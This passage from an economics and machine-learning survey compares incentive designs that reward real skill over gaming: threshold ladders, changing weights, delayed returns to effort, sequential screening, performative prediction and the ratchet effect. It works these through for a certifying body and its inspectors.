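Few people are entirely honest or entirely dishonest, so Huang and colleagues also simulate an agent who decides at random before each test whether to be honest in that period. She makes the best honest effort with probability ρ and the best dishonest effort otherwise. The ladder has ten levels, and the principal's utility is the accuracy of her decisions.

When ρ is above about 0.4, the agent spends most of her time at the top level. But when ρ rises from zero to just under 0.1, the principal's accuracy falls sharply. A pure gamer cannot get past the middle levels because she has to fake everything. An agent who studies occasionally gets close enough to the higher thresholds to fake the rest, so she reaches more levels at which she isn't qualified and cheats there too. Her earnings rise as she studies more.

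A body that persuades its worst cheats to study occasionally could therefore grade less accurately for a while, even though its inspectors are slightly better at their jobs. Its decisions would improve only once it got past this range.

### What a farsighted agent would do

The theorems show which of two fixed habits is better for the agent, but not what she would do if she could choose freely before every test. A greedy agent would always game, but a farsighted one might usually study and occasionally game, or save her effort for certain levels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this as a major limitation.

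They also state that a farsighted gamer would act exactly like a greedy one, but they don't prove this, and it seems unlikely. Her skill fades whatever she does, but her level carries over to the next period, so looking ahead should change how much a promotion is worth to her.

To approximate the farsighted agent's best plan, they use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. They train it on ladders with a top threshold of 10, for about 2,000 episodes of 2,500 steps. They repeat the training ten times for each ladder and keep the plan with the highest reward. On ladders with many small steps, the agent improves more than she games, although improvement costs more. She doesn't stop gaming altogether, as she does on a well-designed ladder in the main model. Some of the remaining gaming may be due to imperfect training. (It is also unclear how patient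 this agent is. The paper gives a value of 0.604 for β, but in the simulations that symbol seems to stand for how readily the test leaves a result undecided.)

When tests make random errors, the principal's accuracy generally falls as she adds levels, because thresholds that are close together leave her less confident about which level an agent belongs in. The ladder that best encourages study may therefore not be the one that lets her grade agents most accurately.

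## Other designs that use time: changing weights, slow returns to effort and tests in sequence

A ladder scores every test the same way and raises the pass mark as the agent moves up. Other designs change the weights from test to test, wait for effort to produce results, or use several different tests in sequence. In some of these designs, time helps the agent who cheats.

### Weights that change from round to round

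*Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's one-round model to T rounds with the same agent. Before the first round, the principal announces the feature weights for every round, and each round's weights add up to 1. The agent has one unit of effort per round to divide among several activities. There is no pass mark. He wants the highest total score over all rounds, and she wants as much of his effort as possible to go into the activities she values.

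Past effort can count again later. In each round, the agent's features depend on his new effort plus a *state*:

state = starting state + Ω × (effort in all earlier rounds)

For each activity, Ω (omega) gives the share of past effort that still counts. It is positive for studying and zero for cheating.

Their example is the version of Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom in which an hour of study adds only 1 to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 to one mark. With only one round, no weights will make the student study.

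Now suppose there are more rounds and she remembers everything she learns. An hour of study then adds 1 to her grade in this round and every later one, but an hour of cheating helps only once.

| Rounds still to come | Total gain from an hour of study | Total gain from an hour of cheating, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

In a two-round course the student studies in the first round and cheats in the second, and in a ten-round course she studies in the first nine. Harris and colleagues state the result for three or more rounds, but on their numbers it takes only two for her to do some studying. She always cheats in the last round, as would an inspector who knew which test was her last.

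The teacher also has more freedom in early rounds. In the first of three rounds she can use any weights, because cheating can never add more than 3. In the second, neither mark can count for more than two thirds, and in the third, no weights work.

If only a tenth of what the student learns stays with her, study is still the better choice when at least five rounds remain. Harris and colleagues conclude that as long as she retains something, a long enough course will get her to study. (Their general formula for the number of rounds seems to contain a slip, since for this classroom it implies that one round is enough.)

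This conclusion depends on how the model treats time. The tenth that the student retains never fades, and a mark in the last round matters as much to her as one today. Suppose instead that a share γ of her knowledge survives each round and that she discounts later marks by a factor β per round. An hour of study is then worth at most 1 / (1 − βγ), however long the course, and this exceeds 1.5 only if βγ is above one third. On the ladder, improvement can be worthwhile only if (1 − βγ)c⁺ is below c⁻. In this classroom, a point gained by studying takes 1.5 times as much effort as a point gained by cheating, so βγ must again be above one third. Harris and colleagues leave discounting to future work.

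The fixed budget also makes the teacher's job easier, because the student has an hour to fill and the teacher only has to influence how she fills it. An inspector, by contrast, can stay in the bottom grade and do nothing, which is why a ladder's thresholds can't be too far apart. Harris and colleagues also try a cost that grows with the square of total effort, and their conclusions mostly hold. With a fixed budget, the agent puts all of each round's effort into one activity, while the principal usually spreads her weights over several features. With the quadratic cost, the agent usually spreads effort over several activities and the principal puts all her weight on one feature.

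### Finding the best weights

Harris and colleagues prove that, as in the one-round model, weighted sums can induce any plan of effort that more complicated monotone rules can. They call a plan *dominated* if the agent could do at least as well on every feature in every round and still have some effort left over. No sensible agent follows a dominated plan, and every other plan is a best response to some sequence of weighted sums.

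The proof also gives a way to find the weights, by calculating the least total effort that matches the plan's features in every round. If this equals the agent's whole budget, the plan isn't dominated. The same calculation gives the weight on each feature in each round, which is the extra effort needed to raise that feature slightly. The weights don't have to add up to 1 in each round, so some tests may need to count for more than others.

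To compute the equilibrium, Harris and colleagues assume that features rise in proportion to effort. The agent can then plan each round separately, choosing the activity that adds most to his present and future scores combined. The principal's problem is harder, because a small change in her weights can make him switch activities completely. Harris and colleagues therefore search over plans of effort instead of weights. They use the least-effort calculation to check whether the principal can induce a given plan, and a general optimisation method by Kalai and Vempala uses the results to search for the best one. They then convert that plan into weights. According to their theorem, these weights are very probably close to optimal, and the method finds them in a reasonable amount of computing time.

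The theorem requires the set of plans that the principal can induce to be *convex*, which means that she can also induce any mixture of two such plans. Harris and colleagues state that this always holds when features rise in proportion to effort, but Kleinberg and Raghavan's original classroom is a counterexample. An hour of study there adds 2 to both the test and homework marks. If only the test counts, the student spends the hour cheating on it, and if only the homework counts, she spends it copying. No rule will get her to split the hour evenly between cheating and copying, because that would add 1.5 to both marks, and she could get the same from 45 minutes of study. The method may still find good weights in such cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

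### Effort that pays off slowly

In the student example, studying raises marks in the same round. *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (Xie, Tan and Zhang, 2024) instead models effort that takes time to show results, as when a borrower repays her debts and her credit score recovers months later. The principal has an ideal mix of skills, and x measures how closely the agent's mix matches it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The principal accepts the agent once x reaches a single threshold μ.

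At the start, the agent chooses an effort k between 0 and 1. Her skills then move towards the ideal in every period, and after t periods her match x_t satisfies

1/x_t² − 1 = (1/x_0² − 1) / (1 + k)²ᵗ.

The left-hand side is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. Each period divides it by (1 + k)². Any positive effort therefore gets her to the threshold eventually, and more effort gets her there sooner.

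Acceptance is worth 1 to her. If it comes after H periods, her payoff is βᴴ − k. Take an agent with a β of 0.8 who starts at 0.6 and faces a threshold of 0.8. Her best effort is about 0.28, which gets her accepted after 2.4 periods and leaves her with a payoff of 0.31. An agent who starts at 0.3 does nothing, because the wait would be too long for any effort to be worthwhile. Xie and colleagues show that an agent makes an effort only if

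½ × ln(1/β) × ln[(1/x_0² − 1) / (1/μ² − 1)] < 0.3164.

In the example, this means starting above about 0.31. An agent who starts just above that point invests about 0.32, and one who starts just below it invests nothing, so raising the threshold slightly can make an agent give up a substantial effort.

On the ladder, later tests make honest effort more attractive because lasting skill will save effort on them. This model has only one reward and no later test, so time just delays the reward.

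The principal wants the largest total improvement. A higher threshold makes the agents who try improve more, but fewer agents try. Suppose starting values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If β is 0.9, the best threshold is about 0.93, and everyone who starts between 0.13 and 0.93 improves. If β is 0.8, the best threshold drops to 0.81, only those who start between 0.31 and 0.81 improve, and the total improvement is more than 60% smaller. Xie and colleagues prove that the best threshold is lower for less patient agents whenever there is a single best one. They find the same pattern in simulations based on exam scores and credit scores.

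The principal can also estimate how patient the agents are. The appendix to the full version of *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* proposes publishing any threshold and noting the lowest starting score among the people who respond. If the threshold is 0.8 and nobody below 0.31 responds, β must be about 0.8. This method assumes that everyone who responds is honest, which a certifying body can't count on.

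### Adding gaming and forgetting

Xie and colleagues then let agents fake progress instead of improving. The principal always catches anyone who appears to improve faster than the hardest-working honest agent could, so a cheat copies that agent's progress exactly. The principal still detects her with probability P and, if it does, never accepts her. Faking also reduces her utility by the distance faked.

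The agent who starts at 0.6 can fake her way to 0.8 in less than one period. With no risk of detection, her payoff is 0.83 − 0.20 = 0.63, twice what she gets from honest effort. She prefers honest effort once P is above about 38%.

For high thresholds, Xie and colleagues prove a more general pattern. Without detection, the agents nearest the threshold cheat. With a moderate risk of detection, those very close to the threshold stop cheating, because a little honest effort will soon get them accepted. Those furthest away don't cheat either, because the distance is too great to be worth faking. With a threshold of 0.995 and a β of about 0.91, agents who start between 0.36 and the threshold cheat if P is zero, but only those between 0.80 and 0.97 do if P is 50%. Above some level of P nobody cheats, and this level is higher for less patient agents. Agents here therefore stay honest mainly because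 they might be caught, whereas the ladder doesn't use detection.

Forgetting also works differently here. On the ladder, an inspector can study each year to replace what she has lost, but here an agent who doesn't learn everything at the start slips back towards her original skills and ends up somewhere between them and the ideal. The effort of 0.28 that used to be best would now never get our agent past 0.78, so she would never be accepted at a threshold of 0.8. Xie and colleagues show that no agent's best effort exceeds 0.35, which would take our agent to 0.82 at most. Honest agents may therefore never reach a demanding threshold. The paper doesn't model gaming and forgetting together, so it doesn't show which of these agents would cheat instead.

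The appendix suggests giving people nearer goals, such as several quizzes during a course or an internship before a permanent job. That is close to the idea of a ladder, although the model has only one threshold and the idea isn't tested.

### When passing tests one at a time is easier

Employers often screen candidates with several tests in sequence, and a candidate who has passed one test no longer has to meet its standard. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Strategic Screening*, show how she can exploit this. In their model, the firm considers her qualified only if her original features would pass every test. She knows all the tests in advance and can change her features before each one, at a cost equal to the distance she moves them.

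In their example, she starts with two features that are both 0 and faces these tests:

- **First test:** 4 × (second feature) − 3 × (first feature) must be at least 1.
- **Second test:** the first feature must be at least 1.

If she has to pass both tests at once, her lowest-cost option is to raise both features to 1, at a cost of √2 (about 1.41). If she takes them one after the other, she can raise the second feature to 0.25, pass the first test, and then raise the first feature to 1, for a total cost of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Her final features would fail the first test, but she doesn't have to take it again.

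The route requiring the least effort takes 1.24 and involves some planning, because she moves a little towards the second test while preparing for the first. If she took the shortest way past each test as it came, her total effort would be 1.32.

Testing in sequence can reduce the change an agent must make by an arbitrarily large amount. Cohen and colleagues construct pairs of tests that point in nearly opposite directions, so an agent can meet both at once only by changing one feature by a very large amount. If the agent takes the tests in sequence, it can instead move the other feature up by 1 for the first test and then down by 2 for the second, a total change of only 3. Qiu and Shan's banks do something similar when they adjust their assets between reporting dates.

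Cohen and colleagues prove that taking the tests in sequence saves an agent no effort if higher features never hurt on any test. The example doesn't meet this condition, because a higher first feature helps on the second test but hurts on the first. Real tests sometimes don't meet it either, for instance when an employer turns down an overqualified applicant. The certificate meets it, since it has a single score and higher is always better, so its inspectors can't save effort in this way by taking their tests one grade at a time.

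The firm can keep out every unqualified candidate by making each test stricter by the greatest distance any candidate is willing to move. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as long as none of the original tests is redundant, no other set of linear tests that keeps out every unqualified candidate lets more qualified ones through. With these stricter tests, a sequence is better for the firm than a single combined test, because the candidates who take the easier route through the sequence are now the qualified ones. They still have to spend effort or money to pass, like the inspectors who bought leaked answers to show knowledge they already had.

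Cohen and colleagues assume that changing features never makes an agent more qualified, so their model doesn't cover honest effort. The same loophole exists when the changes are real, as they are in Qiu and Shan's model. A firm that needs both skills at once could test them together or repeat the first test later.

### How much of the past a rating should count

A ladder's only record of an inspector's past scores is her current grade. Would a longer memory make people work harder?

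In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2021) look for the rating that gets the most effort from a worker. They use the *career concerns* framework from economics, in which people work hard now because good results improve what others think of their ability. The best rating is a weighted sum of past observations, with weights that depend on the type of information and its age.

This rating is not *Markov*, meaning that the current rating isn't enough to work out how the next one will behave, but it is the sum of two Markov processes. A principal who kept only the latest rating would therefore lose information she needs.

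More surprisingly, extra effort can lower some of the worker's future ratings. If the rating is a weighted sum, this means some good results eventually count against her. It would be hard to explain to an inspector why an excellent score from a few years ago now lowers her rating.

These results suggest that keeping only the current grade on record restricts the certificate's design and may make it worse. They don't show that the certificate should use a longer record, because Hörner and Lambert study how much effort a rating can produce, whereas the certifying body must consider which kind of effort it gets.

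### The ladder and its relatives

Huang and colleagues consider Harris and colleagues' model the closest to their own, and say they add discounting and skill that fades. In Huang and colleagues' model, the agent also chooses in each period whether to improve or game the score, while Xie and colleagues' agent commits to one or the other at the start.

| Design | What the principal sets | What carries over | What the agent does |
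|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold ladder (Huang and colleagues) | A threshold for each level | The level and a fading share of skill | Improves, games or does nothing in each period |
| Changing weights (Harris and colleagues) | Weights on the features in each round | A fixed share of past study, which doesn't fade | Divides a fixed budget of effort in each round |
| Slow returns (Xie and colleagues) | One threshold | The effects of one early effort | Decides at the start how much to invest, or games and risks detection |
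| Tests in sequence (Cohen and colleagues) | Several tests and their pass marks | The features as last changed | Takes the cheapest route past each test in turn, without improving |
| Motivational rating (Hörner and Lambert) | How the rating combines past results | The record of past results | Decides how hard to work |

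## What happens if the principal can change the thresholds later

In Huang and colleagues' model, the principal designs the ladder once and makes no further decisions. A real certifying body could change its thresholds and pay every year. Huang and colleagues don't analyse this case, but one can infer from their model what such a principal would want to do and how the agent would respond.

### A promise worth breaking

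Consider an inspector who has climbed the five-grade ladder and holds grade 5 with an attribute of 80. The inference rests on five premises:

1. Her skill no longer depends on her effort, because forgetting and the leg-up cancel out.
2. She can't undo her investment. She has spent $16,000 on 80 points of study.
3. The body would like to pay less, or to have more skilled inspectors, as the principal does in Huang and colleagues' simulation.
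4. The body is free to change the ladder after she has climbed it.
5. Inspectors know all this before they start.

Suppose the body wants to save money. It pays her 30 a year, in units of $200. If it stopped, she would still score 80, keep her grade and be just as good at her job, so the body gains by cutting her pay to nothing. (The model gives her no way to leave. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) studies an agent who can turn down the second period's terms. The body could not push an inspector with that option below what she would earn elsewhere.) A newcomer who expects her pay to stop the year after she reaches the top faces yearly payoffs of −12.5, −5, 2.5 and 10, followed by nothing. Their discounted total is −9.8, so she would rather stay in grade 1 than climb.

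A body that wants more skill can instead raise the top threshold, say from 80 to 100. To keep her grade, the inspector would have to study 20 points now and 2 points in every later year, at a total present cost of 28. Dropping to grade 4 would cost her 7.5 a year in pay, or 37.5 in total, so she studies, and the body gets 20 points of skill without paying any more. But a newcomer who foresees the change values reaching the top grade at 40.2 instead of 51.7. She can get 42.7 by stopping at grade 4, provided the body doesn't change that grade, so she stops there with an attribute of 60 instead of the 100 the body wanted.

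Grade 4 isn't safe either, because an inspector on this ladder can hold any grade without effort once she has the skill for it. Suppose first that there is no leg-up, and that the body sets thresholds and pay at the start of each year and honours them for that year only. If inspectors expect no pay from next year on, lasting skill is worth nothing to them, and any pay the body offers this year will only encourage gaming. The body does better to offer none, and the inspectors do nothing. This outcome, in which nobody studies and skill fades to zero, is a subgame perfect equilibrium that replaces the announced ladder. If the game has a known last year, backward induction rules out any other outcome. With a leg-up, the body may still want people in high grades, because the grades themselves make them better, but it doesn't have to pay them for staying there.

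If there is no known last year, inspectors could threaten to stop studying permanently once the body breaks its promise. This threat works when the top grade takes effort to keep. On the four-grade ladder, an inspector with the top grade has to relearn 3.75 points a year, so her skill would begin to fall soon after her pay stopped. On the five-grade ladder, keeping the top grade takes no effort, so she has none to withdraw. Skill maintains itself on a ladder whose thresholds lie where forgetting and the leg-up cancel, which makes such a ladder attractive but also gives the body the least reason to keep paying.

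### The ratchet effect

Economists call this a *hold-up problem*, in which one side invests and the other then takes the return. It arises even if the body knows exactly how hard studying is for each inspector. If it doesn't know, there is a second problem, because the body can also learn from each inspector's results how much more it could ask of her.

The classic setting is central planning, where a factory that beats its target gets a higher target next year, so managers learn to hold back output. In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) analyse a planner who cannot commit to how she will revise the firm's incentive scheme. Their 1983 working paper gives the full argument. Only the firm knows whether its productivity is high or low. In each of two periods, the planner offers a fixed payment plus a bonus per unit of output.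 Paying the firm is costly for her, so she wants to leave it as little profit as she can.

To put numbers on their example, suppose making y units costs the productive firm y²/4 and the unproductive one y²/2, and the bonus is 1 per unit. Leaving aside the fixed payment, the productive firm maximizes its profit by making 2 units, which earns it 2 − 1 = 1. If it makes only 1 unit, as the unproductive firm would, it earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Hiding its productivity therefore costs it 0.25 in the first period.

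In the second period, a planner who has seen 2 units knows that the firm is productive and reduces the fixed payment until the firm earns nothing. A planner who has seen 1 unit concludes that the firm is unproductive and sets a payment that would leave an unproductive firm with nothing, so a productive firm that held back earns 0.5. Holding back is worthwhile if 0.5β exceeds 0.25, that is, if β is above one half, so patience favours it here, whereas on the ladder patience favours honest study.

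The planner can make hiding more expensive by raising the first-period bonus. With a β of 0.8, she would have to raise it to about 1.26 to ensure that the productive firm reveals itself. If a unit of output is worth only 1 to her, she may prefer to let the firm hide. Freixas and colleagues show that, for a given first-period scheme, the productive firm either reveals itself, imitates the unproductive one, or chooses between the two at random. If hiding costs more at higher bonuses, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as in a one-period relationship. Sometimes the planner does best with a first-period scheme so demanding that the unproductive firm doesn't operate, even though she would want it to operate if there were only one period.

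This equilibrium requires more than subgame perfection. Rasmusen points out that when players have private information, the only subgame is often the whole game, so subgame perfection rules out very little. Freixas and colleagues use *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which also specifies what the planner believes after each level of output and requires those beliefs to be consistent with the firm's strategy. Modeling a certifying body that revises its ladder without seeing x would also require perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

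The ratchet effect doesn't arise in Huang and colleagues' model, because their principal already knows the agent's costs. It would arise if the body adjusted the ladder in response to inspectors' results, because inspectors would then have a reason to seem slow to learn.

Freixas and colleagues note that the planner always prefers to commit if she can, since she could announce in advance the schemes she would have chosen anyway. They also suggest three reasons why planners rarely do: nobody may believe the promise, a successor may not feel bound by it, and a long-term plan takes a lot of work to write, especially if it has to allow for everything the planner might learn.

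### Sticking to a rule that looks wrong

Commitment can also help a principal who cares only about accuracy and has no interest in anyone's effort. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a designer who wants to match a decision to each agent's natural score, the one she would have without gaming. The designer multiplies the observed score by a weight w and adds a constant. Agents differ in how good they are at gaming, and all of them game more when w is higher:

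observed score = natural score + w × gaming ability

In their worked example, natural scores and gaming ability vary equally and independently, so the formula gives an average squared error of (1 − w)² + w⁴.

| Rule | Weight w | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trust the score as if nobody gamed | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keep refitting until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
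| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A designer who has committed to a weight of 0.59 will be tempted to abandon it, because a weight of 0.74 would better fit the data she collects under that rule. Switching would reduce the error to 0.26 if agents didn't react. But they would react, and if she kept refitting, she would end up at a weight of 0.68 with an error of 0.32.

The best rule uses a lower weight than the refitted one. Reducing the weight slightly from 0.68 barely affects how well the designer uses the data she has, but it noticeably improves the data because people game less. This depends on people differing in gaming ability, since if everyone gamed equally well, she could subtract the same amount from every score and would gain nothing from commitment. The result can also reverse if she cares enough about gaming ability itself, for example because students who prepare well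 for tests also do well in later courses.

All effort in this model is gaming, so the model doesn't cover whether inspectors would study. It does show that a body can be right to keep a rule that its own latest data seem to contradict.

### Retraining a classifier

In machine learning, the principal often revises her rule by retraining a classifier on the data that people produced in response to the previous one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two possible outcomes. A rule is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest error on the data that people produce in response to it, so retraining returns the same rule. It is *performatively optimal* if no other rule would have a lower error once people had responded to that other rule.

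Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose one kind of coin would land heads 70% of the time if the forecast were 50%, and each 10-point increase in the forecast raises the true chance by 2 points. (A second kind favours tails in the same way.) The stable forecast for the first kind is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The higher forecast is further from the true chance, but it makes the coin predictable enough to lower the average squared error.

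Perdomo and colleagues show that strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, and that the principal's best rule in the Stackelberg game is the performatively optimal one. Like Frankel and Kartik's weight of 0.59, this rule generally requires commitment, because a principal who retrained on the resulting data would move away from it.

Retraining may never settle. If the outcome is always 0 after a forecast of at least one half and always 1 after a lower forecast, the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable rule if the measure of error is smooth and sufficiently curved and the data don't respond too strongly to changes in the rule. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal rules are close together, and they get closer as the response weakens. *The Stability of Online Algorithms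 in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that any learning method with low *regret*, meaning that it does almost as well as the best fixed rule in hindsight, reaches stability without such conditions, though the stable outcome may not be a good one. Because some problems have no single stable rule, this result has to count a mixture of rules as stable too.

These results don't transfer easily to a ladder. As Podimata explains, performative prediction assumes that people's features respond smoothly to the rule, instead of deriving the response from what people want. But on the four-grade certificate, a slightly higher threshold makes a beginner give up. The basic framework also requires the same rule to produce the same data whenever the principal uses it, whereas inspectors' responses depend on the skill they have already built up. A later survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*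 (2023), describes extensions in which the data change over time and retraining converges under a modified limit on how strongly the data respond to the rule.

### The slower side leads

Announcing a rule first may not make the principal the leader. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) that leadership depends on how quickly each side adjusts. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers design their emails to get past it, so the filter's owner leads. If the owner retrains it every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead and have to consider how the filter will react. Ride-hailing drivers have led in this way by logging off together until the pricing algorithm raised fares, then logging back on.

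Zrnic and colleagues prove that when one side adjusts much faster than the other, standard learning methods lead to the equilibrium in which the slower side moves first. Both sides can prefer that the agents move first. In the paper's regression example, agents can shift their features by up to B to raise their predicted outcome, and they always shift by the full B if the decision-maker moves first. If the agents move first, they never shift by more than 1, because they know that heavier gaming will make the decision-maker rely less on their features. With B = 2 and the true effect of the features set to 1, having the agents move first raises their gain from 0.4 to 0.5 and lowers the part of the decision-maker's loss that gaming causes from 0.4 to 0.25. The order of moves makes no difference if B is 1 or less. Simulations of a classifier show a similar pattern.

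This restraint comes from treating the whole population as one player. A single inspector among thousands can't change the body's rule by gaming less, so she would have little reason to hold back. The model also treats all changes as gaming, so it doesn't contradict the case for commitment on a ladder, where the principal needs people to invest in skill before rewarding them.

For the certificate, which side is faster depends on how often the body revises its ladder relative to the four years it takes to climb. A body that revises it every year is the faster side, while one that revises it every twenty years behaves much like a principal who has committed. A principal can't always choose to be slow, however. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both sides want to lead, each may wait for the other, and possibly neither will act.

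### Making the promise credible

The body could publish its standards and bind itself to them by law or contract. Huang and colleagues assume this commitment in their equilibrium, and Frankel and Kartik calculate its value in their setting. Publishing only the procedure for revising the standards is a weaker promise. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) models a firm that knows how its current performance will affect its future targets but must still weigh today's reward against a harder target later. Freixas and colleagues report Bengt Holmström's result that a revision procedure can nevertheless be better than a fixed scheme.

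The body could also let existing holders keep the terms under which they qualified. This protection would have to start when an inspector joins, because if it covered only grade 5, the body could still raise the remaining thresholds for someone in grade 3 who has already done 40 points of study. The protection would also preserve mistakes, such as thresholds set by overestimating how much inspectors remember. The body could reserve the right to make the ladder easier but never harder, though inspectors might then hold back in the hope of easier terms. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Freixas and colleagues model this kind of protection.

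Finally, the body may keep its word because it cares about its reputation with future inspectors. An inspector who already holds 80 points without effort can't punish a pay cut, but newcomers who hear of it can refuse to work toward 80. This works only if newcomers can see how the body treated earlier cohorts and the people running it care about later ones. The temptation to cut pay also grows as the scheme ages, because the number of holders to pay rises until retirements match new arrivals, while each new cohort stays the same size. Economists have studied reputation in repeated games with a leader, including in a 1996 article by Masaki Aoyagi that Zrnic and colleagues cite. Huang and colleagues' model has a single agent, so the principal has no later cohorts whose effort it could lose.
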